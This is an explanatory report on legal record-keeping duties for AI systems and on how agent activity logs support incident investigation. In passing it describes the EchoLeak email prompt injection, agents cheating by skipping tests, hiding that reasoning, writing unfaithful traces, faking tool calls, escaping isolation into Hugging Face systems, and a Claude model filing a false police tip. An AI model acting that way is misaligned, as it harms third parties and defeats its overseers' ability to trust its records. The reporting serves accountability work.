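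This protection is narrower than a general duty to preserve evidence. The developer must inform the authorities but does not need their permission. The rule covers alterations made as part of an investigation, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a routine update. It also does not mention logs. If a deployer's six-month retention period ends while the developer is still investigating, the deployer could delete the logs unless another law or an order prevents it.

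Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75a(6) of the AI Act, the Office can order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act.

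The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it cannot simply pass the records to a claimant. But a company ordered to retain the records must keep them, so a court can still order it to disclose them. A claimant could benefit from a retention order even without a right to request one. In the peanut case, the model and the app come from different companies, so the AI Office would probably not supervise the app.

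Article 86 applies to most Annex III systems. Someone who faces a significant adverse decision based on such a system's output has the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale observes that this right does not cover how the system produced its output. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that the tool ranked her 140th and that the company interviewed the top 20. That answer may satisfy Article 86 without explaining why the tool ranked her 140th.

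### When these duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the documentation and logging duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a delay from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The regulation also postponed the rules on how long records must be kept and on authorities' access to logs. In recital 40, the legislators explained that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

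Some products may have different rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, including those on documentation and logging, because a product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery is no longer covered by the Act's main regime. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, including ones that reflect the Act's logging and incident rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

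Articles 73 and 86 of the Act were not deferred and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Mahale sees a gap of about sixteen months in which people can demand explanations and developers must investigate incidents, but nobody has to keep the records needed for those explanations and investigations.

The gap is probably wider than that. The European Commission told governments in December 2025 that Article 86 would have no practical effect during a postponement, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6, which defines the category, begins to apply. The Commission was describing a proposal, but the adopted text also defers the relevant parts of Article 6. The Commission did not mention Article 73, but its reasoning would also apply to that article, which likewise covers only high-risk systems.

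The amended Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system reached the market before the new rules begin, the Act applies to its developer and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless. The rules for Annex III systems begin in December 2027, so every such system in use today reached the market before them. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers these systems because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and the list already exists, but this reading seems weaker. Until a court decides, she should not count on getting an explanation under the Act.

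Under Article 111(2), a developer that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling it for years without meeting the logging requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Recital 39 confirms that the date the first unit was sold determines whether this exemption applies. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

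Frequent updates make this exemption harder to keep. A developer that replaces the model inside its tool may have changed the design significantly, and would need good version records to argue otherwise. The delay also affects product liability, because courts are supposed to presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, and the AI Act does not require logging until the dates in 2027 and 2028.

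### Records about general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the meal-ordering agent, have separate duties that apply whether or not the model is put to a high-risk use. Article 53 requires them to document how they trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to FPF, developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

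Developers can sign the Commission's Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping their model documentation for ten years after the model's release. This documentation describes the model as a whole, and Article 53 does not require developers to record the model's inputs and outputs each time it is used.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, to track, document and report serious incidents. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats this duty separately from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. Commitment 9 of the Code explains how to meet the duty, which applies throughout the model's life, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

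The Code calls for more evidence about causes than Article 73 does. A report should set out, as far as the developer knows, the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that contributed to those outputs. Signatories keep the records for at least five years. But a developer can analyse only the inputs it still has. If it deletes prompts after 30 days and learns of an injury after 60, it may have to report that it does not know what the prompts were.

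### New York, California and China

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments may well have removed the requirement to keep testing records, so developers should rely only on the amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

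California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly governs what developers publish. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. An incident report needs little more than the date, why the incident qualifies and a short description. Under the law's one retention rule, a developer that removes sensitive passages from a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years.

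Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The test records that New York's legislature had in mind could still help in an ordinary lawsuit, for example by showing that the developer had seen the model ignore instructions, but they would not show what happened to an individual user.

California's employment rules are more useful for tracing an individual decision. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times as long as the AI Act's minimum. This includes the inputs to a decision, the results, and any data used to adapt the tool to that employer. Once an employer learns of a complaint, it must preserve the relevant records until the case is over.

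China has much broader rules, which are not limited to high-risk uses. Since June 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required network operators, a category that includes most online services, to keep network logs for at least six months. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, let a provider supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but the provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months. These rules are meant to protect network security and trace the source of content, so the logs may show that someone used a service but not what prompt reached the model.

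### Which records the law requires

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation of a high-risk system | Developer | 10 years | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU: logs of a high-risk system | Developer and deployer, for the logs each controls | At least 6 months | Same dates |
| EU: investigation of a serious incident with a high-risk system | Developer | Article 73 sets no period | Formally 2 August 2026; probably no practical effect until the dates above |
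| EU: data that the AI Office orders a company to retain | The company that receives the order | As ordered | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: documentation of a general-purpose model | Developer | 10 years under the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
| EU: serious incidents with a systemic-risk model | Developer | At least 5 years under the Code of Practice | Same dates |
| New York: safety-test records in the 2025 text | Large developer | Deployment plus 5 years | 1 January 2027, if the duty survived the amendments |
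| California: full versions of redacted safety documents | Developer of a frontier model | 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
| California: data from automated employment decisions | Employer | 4 years, longer after a complaint | 1 October 2025 |
| China: network logs | Network operator | At least 6 months | 1 June 2017 |

Few of these duties apply to the agent that ordered the noodles. In the EU, the model's developer must document the model. If the model carries systemic risk and the developer learns of the hospital stay, it may also have to document the incident, because serious harm to one person's health can trigger this duty. The delivery company holds the prompt, the copy of the allergen page and the history of the woman's profile, but the AI Act does not require it to log any of them.

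## Discovery, lost evidence and prosecutors in the United States

If the woman in the peanut case had ordered her noodles in Chicago, no statute like the EU Directive would help her prove a defect. American product liability law is mostly state law, and claimants generally have to prove both defect and causation. But American procedure gives them more ways to get evidence, and it can require a company to keep that evidence before anyone sues.

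### What discovery can reach

Discovery is the American term for the exchange of evidence before trial. In federal court, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side obtain any relevant material that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. The woman would have to allege facts that make her claim plausible, but she would not have to support them with evidence before discovery, as she would under Article 9 of the Directive. The two sides send requests directly to each other, and the judge usually steps in only when they disagree.

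Lawyers can question witnesses under oath before trial. This is useful in AI cases because some facts are not logged. For example, a lawyer could ask the engineer who wrote the scaffolding what it cuts when a prompt gets too long.

An American claimant can subpoena people and companies outside the lawsuit, whereas the Directive's disclosure rule covers only the parties. She could sue the delivery company alone and still demand the developer's version records and the restaurant's old web pages. Companies worried about exposing trade secrets can ask the judge for a protective order.

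Discovery also covers records that a party controls but does not hold. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that a contractual right to obtain evidence from someone else can amount to control. Courts have sanctioned a party that stopped paying its data storage firm, which then deleted the data. So if the delivery company's contract entitles it to the developer's logs of its prompts, the company must try to stop the developer from deleting them.

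### When a company must stop deleting

Federal courts require people and companies to preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. Judges developed this duty over many years. Rule 37(e), which took its present form on 1 December 2015, governs what a court may do when a party breaches the duty and electronic information is lost. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) notes that the rule itself does not create a duty to preserve evidence.

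The timing of the deletion therefore matters. Suppose the delivery company deletes every prompt after 30 days. If the woman says nothing until day 40, the company has probably done nothing wrong, even if the prompt would have proved her case. If she writes the next morning that the app's order put her in hospital, a lawsuit is arguably foreseeable, and a letter from her lawyer would leave little doubt. The company would then have to exempt her order from the deletion schedule, which lawyers call a litigation hold.

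In a Nevada case from early 2015, a grocery chain lost video of a customer's fall, though it had learned within ten days of the accident that she had hired a lawyer. The chain argued that this is not a perfect world and that employees do not always follow policy. The judge called that a "cavalier disregard" of its duties and allowed an instruction letting the jury draw an inference against the chain. The case predates the present rule, which would require proof of intent for the same instruction.

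A company that breaks a separate retention law, such as California's four-year rule for automated employment decisions, has not necessarily breached its duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. But *Rule 37(e)* suggests two ways the violation could count against the company. If the law protects people like the claimant, a court may find that the company should have foreseen her claim. And if the company knew of the law and normally obeyed it, the one lapse may suggest that it deleted the records on purpose.

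### What Rule 37(e) lets a court do

Once a court finds that the duty to preserve data had begun, it asks whether the party took reasonable steps to do so. This test is objective, so good intentions do not excuse carelessness, but it does not demand perfection. Courts consider cost and the party's resources and experience with litigation, and they do not blame a company for data lost in a flood it could not have guarded against. Saving the log of one identified order costs very little, so the delivery company would struggle to justify losing it after a complaint.

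The court must then establish that the data is gone. If the developer still has the prompt that the delivery company deleted, Rule 37(e) provides no remedy, because the claimant can subpoena it from the developer. This is true even if the delivery company deleted its copy to hide the evidence, although the court may punish the attempt under other powers.

Saving a link may not preserve the content it leads to. *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (National Law Review, 2025) describes Hubbard v. Crow, in which the unedited version of a podcast existed only as a hyperlink in an email, and someone later edited the recording at the plaintiffs' request. The defendant asked for sanctions, and the court refused. An AI agent's log can have the same weakness. If it stores the address of a restaurant's allergen page but not the text, an investigator who follows the link will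 see the current page, which may differ from the one the agent read.

If the data is permanently lost and the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It might bar the company from introducing certain evidence, or let the jury hear how the data was lost and consider that along with the other evidence. Neither measure requires proof that the company meant to destroy evidence.

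A court may impose the harshest measures only if the party that lost the data acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". These measures are presuming that the lost data was unfavourable to that party, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, and deciding the whole case against that party. A company that deletes a log to keep it out of court presumably expects the log to hurt its case. Carelessness alone is poor evidence of what a lost log contained, because the company may have no idea what was in it, and the log might even have cleared the company.

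Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed the presumption that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, even if that party had only been negligent. One draft of the new rule, which Allman (2024) quotes, would have required substantial prejudice and either wilful conduct or bad faith. The final rule is stricter about the party's state of mind but does not require proof of prejudice, because a party that destroys evidence on purpose has probably destroyed something that mattered.

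In *Carrie Gregory v. State of Montana* (2024), the state's surveillance system had automatically deleted the original footage of a disputed event, leaving only a cellphone video of a playback. The trial judge treated a disputed point as conclusively settled against the state. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the judge could not do so without finding that the state intended to deprive the other party of the footage, and that a court's general authority over litigation was not a way around this requirement.

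These limits apply only to electronic information. Some federal courts still allow severe sanctions when a party negligently destroys a physical object, and one appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case after the plaintiff let someone destroy the car at issue. A company that scraps a damaged delivery robot could therefore face harsher sanctions than one that deletes the robot's logs.

American law protects evidence earlier than the EU Directive does, but makes the strongest remedy harder to obtain. The woman's complaint could oblige the company to preserve evidence months before she sues, which the Directive does not provide for. But a European court must presume a defect when a company withholds evidence it had to disclose, whatever the company's motive. To get a comparable presumption about lost data, an American claimant must prove that the company intended to deprive the other side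 of it, and a 30-day deletion schedule applied to every customer is weak evidence of that intent. This gives companies an incentive to choose short schedules.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A federal case in Miami shows how these rules work when a product's maker also controls its recordings. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked away to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 miles an hour, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

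Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe but had not warned the driver, and that Tesla should have geofenced the system, restricting it by location to the large roads it was designed for. Tesla replied that it tells drivers in its manuals to be ready to intervene at all times (Fortune, 2025).

The claimants wanted a file called the collision snapshot, which held the camera video and other sensor data from the moments before the crash. Electrek (2025), a site sharply critical of Tesla's conduct, reconstructs the file's history from the trial transcript. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed the data into one file, uploaded it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, as was standard practice after an upload. For years afterwards, Tesla said it did not have the file.

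*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes what happened to the other copies. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the server. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports that an engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved.

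The police still had the Autopilot computer in 2024. Tesla suggested powering it on to see what it held, but the claimants' side feared that an automatic software update would overwrite the evidence. The two sides agreed on terms for access. Working from a forensic copy, a hacker known as greentheonly found the data within a few minutes. The car had marked it for deletion but not yet erased it. He also confirmed that Tesla's server had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, testified about the recovery at trial. Tesla then acknowledged that it had the file on its own servers, and its lawyer told the jury, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did."

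The recovered data established that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and was planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. Both sides accepted the video, but Tesla argued from it that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the claimants argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

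The recording was not enough to decide between them. At a steady 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in about 1.3, so a warning at the first detection would have given a man reaching for his phone very little time to look up and brake. But an attentive driver might have seen the junction long before the car registered an obstacle, and a warning based on map data could also have come earlier. The recording shows what the car detected, but not what would have happened with a better warning, a watchful driver, or if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. Sensor data also cannot settle whether Tesla should have allowed Autopilot there at all, because that is a question about acceptable design.

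In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, made up of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to repay what the claimants had spent on recovering the data. This is consistent with Rule 37(e), because the file was no longer lost and nobody had proved intent. Jurors still heard how the file had gone missing. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the reporters that the dispute had probably had a significant effect on the verdict, though Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue".

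Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. The case later went to a federal appeals court, where it was pending in July 2026. That month, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Electrek's coverage. Based on the reported figures, that limit would cut the punitive award to about $129 million. In September, Tesla settled a different lawsuit, over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026).

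The Benavides claimants were lucky that the police had kept a physical computer for five years. The hacker says Tesla has since restricted access so tightly that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Someone injured by an online agent usually has no such device to examine, because the prompt and the tool results pass through other people's servers.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

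Federal prosecutors have also begun to ask about AI records. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". The term is broader than it sounds, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The guidance memorandum ties it to a statutory definition that includes many ordinary business tools.

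Attorney General Todd Blanche's memorandum asks prosecutors to examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of what people did around it, including their instructions, decisions and any warnings (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

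This test covers more than a typical technical log. Robinson imagines an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract overnight, emails the supplier and books the order. The model's inputs and outputs might show how it chose the price, but prosecutors would also need approvals and staff messages to learn whether a manager had authorised the change or ignored an earlier warning.

The memorandum also mentions zero data retention, meaning that the AI provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. A delivery company could defend zero retention more easily if it stored the prompts itself. It is less clear how prosecutors will treat a company that chose zero retention to protect its users' privacy. Privacy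 and the need to keep evidence have also conflicted in the dispute over ChatGPT logs.

The guidance, as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. It does not make a company criminally liable just because its AI behaved unexpectedly. Prosecutors must still prove every element of an offence, including the required state of mind. They may give a company credit for a sound programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem early enough to fix and report it.

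Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. This gives companies a practical reason to keep records, because a company that cannot explain what its agent did may find it harder to argue that its controls worked. An injured person cannot enforce the memorandum, but she may benefit from it indirectly, since records that a company keeps for prosecutors are also open to discovery in her lawsuit. If the company adopts a retention policy in response to the memorandum and then departs from it only for her order, she also has some evidence of intent under Rule 37(e).

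### Liability bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would make AI companies easier to sue. One is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, so both the deployer and the original developer would want version records that show who changed what.

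The bill would give claimants across the country a common basis for suing, but they would still have to show that the defect caused the harm. Even if the law treated the agent in the peanut case as a product, that would not establish whether its scaffolding cut the allergy note.

In September 2026, senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Such a law would make activity logs important for dividing blame, because a developer would want to show that a customer had removed a safeguard, and the customer would want to show that the agent had ignored its instructions. Criminal cases would also raise the question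 of what each person knew, which a log of the model's outputs cannot show.

A House Democrat followed in October with draft legislation to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks.

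A new right to sue does not by itself make a company keep logs for longer. It could have some effect through the existing duty to preserve evidence, because a company that knows its users have a clear legal claim will find it harder to argue that a lawsuit was unforeseeable. But if nobody complains within 30 days, the company could still lawfully delete the prompt unless the statute also set a minimum retention period.

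The main objection to wider liability is that it could discourage useful products. The three attorneys general make that argument against the punitive damages in Benavides. A Florida state senator proposed limiting the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but his bill stalled in committee in March 2026. Opponents can also point out that the Benavides jury held Tesla liable without any special AI statute, which suggests that existing law already gives people an adequate right to sue. But the claimants had trouble getting evidence, and needed more than six years and a computer held in police storage to win their verdict. A bill that only defines who is liable would leave much of that difficulty in place.

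The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these proposals that have not passed by then.

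## Logs of what an AI system did

The usefulness of a court order for a company's logs depends on what the company recorded. If the delivery company recorded only that its agent placed an order at 7.02 p.m., the woman in the peanut case would learn nothing that she couldn't already see on her phone.

Ezell and colleagues describe a full activity log as having separate entries for the model and for each part of the scaffolding, such as filters that block unsafe text and code that turns the model's answer into an order. If one model writes replies and another checks them, investigators need the logs from both.

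### The parts of an activity log

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company adds to every use of its system. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. An investigator with only the users' messages and Grok's replies might have blamed the model's training.

The log should also include the user's exact words. "Order me some dinner" leaves the agent far more to decide than "order the vegetable curry", but an entry such as "user requested food" could describe either request.

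Retrieved material is everything the agent reads while it works, such as web pages, emails and search results. It can be wrong or out of date, or contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to make the agent disregard its instructions. The log has to keep the text itself, not just a link to it.

Many models work through a problem in a written reasoning trace before they answer or act. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests for its code.

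Tool calls are the agent's requests to outside software, and the log should pair each one with its result, including any error. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's past orders but sometimes hits a limit on the number of requests and gives generic advice instead. Without the error message, an investigator would probably conclude that the model had ignored the order history. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

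Each filter needs its own entries, showing what it examined and whether it let the text or action through. Timestamps put all these entries in order, and identifiers connect them to a session, a user and a model version. Identifiers are especially useful when someone has a complaint. For example, users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company uses to find the right log.

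Ezell and colleagues match each item to the kinds of cause it can help identify: system factors (design choices), contextual factors (the circumstances of one use) and cognitive errors (the agent's visible failures).

| Log item | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors | What it could show in the peanut case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No | Whether the agent had instructions to check allergies |
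| User prompt | No | Yes | No | What the woman asked for that evening |
| Retrieved material | No | Yes | No | What the allergen page listed |
| Scaffolding logs, including filter decisions | Yes | No | No | Whether the software cut the allergy note |
| Reasoning trace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether it mentions an allergy |
| Responses and actions, including tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which dish the agent ordered |
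| Timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which model version handled the order |

An item marked "no" for a kind of cause can still help investigators identify it, because they usually have to compare several items. The user prompt and the allergen page cannot prove a cognitive error by themselves, but investigators need to check that the allergy was in the text the model received before they can conclude that the model missed it.

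### A sample log of the peanut order

Here is an invented log of the order that put the woman in hospital. Each entry carries the same order number.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19:02:11 | App | Session starts; profile lists a peanut allergy, entered 4 October |
| 19:02:12 | Scaffolding | Prompt exceeds length limit; removes profile notes, keeps last 20 orders |
| 19:02:12 | Model | Receives prompt (full text saved); model version released the night before |
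| 19:02:15 | Model | Reasoning trace: no dietary needs given, user often orders noodles |
| 19:02:16 | Browser tool | Opens restaurant's allergen page (copy saved); noodle dish contains wheat, soy, peanuts |
| 19:02:18 | Allergen filter | Looks for allergies in the prompt; finds none; allows the order |
| 19:02:19 | Ordering tool | Orders the noodle dish; restaurant confirms |

Assuming nobody has altered the log, it rules out two of the four explanations. The woman had entered her allergy weeks earlier, and the restaurant's page was accurate, since the copy the agent received listed peanuts.

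The log rules out most of a third explanation. The new model handled the order, but it cannot have paid too little attention to a note that never reached it. The old model might still have asked about allergies before ordering a dish with peanuts, but only replaying the order on that version could test this.

The log directly supports the remaining explanation, that the scaffolding cut the note. It also shows a fault that was not on the original list. The allergen filter searched the shortened prompt instead of the profile, so it missed the allergy for the same reason the model did. Both faults are in the delivery company's software, so the log supports the developer's defence as the maker of a component.

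The case would be much harder if the saved page had listed no peanuts. The log would then show two independent errors, and the but-for test fails in such cases.

### What only Microsoft's logs could show about EchoLeak

In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used instructions hidden in an email, outsiders had to work without a log.

Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the attacker's text reached Copilot through an inbox it had access to, and that Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped the confidential data from leaving. They could not determine how the filters worked, what kinds of email would get past them, or whether the model had identified the hidden instructions as malicious.

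The filter's log entries would show whether it examined the email and passed it, or never examined emails. The full prompt would show whether the scaffolding had marked the email as text from an outsider. The reasoning trace might show how the model treated the instructions.

The answers matter because each fault needs a different repair. A company might need to apply an existing filter to emails, build a better filter, label outside text more clearly or retrain the model. Ezell and colleagues add that Microsoft's records would help investigators judge whether its fix was adequate and how much risk remained.

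### What belongs in an incident report

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep and show to investigators on request, because some logs are too sensitive to publish. Microsoft, for example, could hardly have published a full log of an attack on confidential emails.

An incident report should identify the exact model and system version, link to any public documentation, and describe the tools the agent used and what they allowed it to do. It can include a redacted log, or parts of the log that reveal nothing about the user. If a tool's documentation is public, the report can link to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

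The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. It should also keep the system's documentation and change logs, along with details of each tool interaction, such as how the agent got access and what information the tool returned. In severe cases, investigators may also need supervised access to the scaffolding code or the model.

For the peanut case, the report might state that the scaffolding removed the profile notes from a long prompt and that the filter did not check the profile. That would be enough to warn other companies with similar software. The woman's 20 previous orders, which could reveal her religion or her health, would stay in the company's files.

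Some evidence may exist only on the user's side, such as their browser settings or the permissions they gave the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share this evidence voluntarily, as many software companies already do with crash reports.

### Who authorised the action

The sample log does not show who was responsible for the faulty software. Somebody at the delivery company set the length limit, decided which notes to cut first and approved the new model for live orders. A log designed for debugging may not record any of these decisions or who made them, because an engineer fixing the program mainly needs to know what it did.

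Shi and DiFranzo point out that a trace can record tool calls without recording which version of the policy allowed them. Of the 63 public sources they examined, 40 clearly showed how agents use tools, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or a policy could stop an action.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions alongside technical events. The audit trail has entries for approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements, such as one about a dataset's licence. Each entry records who made the decision, why, and any conditions, such as limiting use to a pilot group.

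Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the trail to look up which model and prompt template were in use that day, whether anyone had made an emergency change, and who had authorised it. It would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one event caused another.

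The audit trail may contain much less about the conversation. It can store hashes and redacted summaries to protect privacy and limit volume, with a pointer to fuller logs that fewer people are allowed to open. The prototype, a small Python library, records a hash of each request and response and can include a short text preview. The woman could learn from those entries alone who approved the new model, but not whether her allergy note was in the prompt. Ezell and colleagues ask for complete inputs and outputs but give less attention to approvals. A company that wants to trace harms needs both kinds of record, with the same identifiers in each.

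Both designs are mainly for auditors and investigators. Users would also benefit from a short, readable list of what the agent did for them. If the app had shown "dietary needs found: none" next to the order, the woman might have cancelled it before the food arrived.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

The reasoning trace is potentially one of the most informative parts of the log because it can help to identify all three kinds of cause. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always match the reasoning that produced the model's output. They cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues that found unfaithful explanations of this kind. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the finding does not show how often today's models give such explanations.

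A trace can be unfaithful because the model generates it, and the final action need not depend on it. Suppose the agent writes in its trace that it chose the noodles for their good reviews, but it really chose them because they came first on the menu. An investigator could test this by moving the noodles to the bottom and running the order again. If the agent then chose the dish that was now first and praised its reviews, the original trace would have been a poor guide to why the agent chose the noodles.

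Training can also affect how much a trace reveals. Ezell and colleagues describe research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which OpenAI's models reasoned about cheating in their traces before they cheated, which made the traces useful evidence. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising models for such reasoning could lead them to hide the behaviour. The developer's change log should therefore record whether training penalised anything in the traces. Without that information, an investigator cannot know how much weight to give to a trace in which nothing looks wrong.

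A trace is better evidence that the model received a piece of information than that it didn't. If the trace mentions the peanut allergy and the agent orders the noodles anyway, the allergy note almost certainly reached the model. If the trace doesn't mention the allergy, the note may have been missing, or the model may have received it and not written about it. The saved prompt shows far more reliably whether the model received the note.

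It is safer to take the record of a tool call from the software that carried it out than from the model's own text. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review that found faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

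### Logs that nobody has reviewed

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

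The model reached a page about a homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they had known nothing about the incident. When they checked the website's records, they found the tip marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them.

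Two organisations had therefore held a record of the false tip for more than two months without realising what it was. The police could not have traced it to Anthropic from the form alone. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the transcript that explained the tip would have been gone six weeks before anyone looked for it.

Anthropic could see from the transcript what instructions the model had received, which page it had visited and what it had written. The company concluded that the model appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it said further analysis might change its view. The gap in the instructions is a plausible contributing cause, and it would have been hard to identify from the tip alone.

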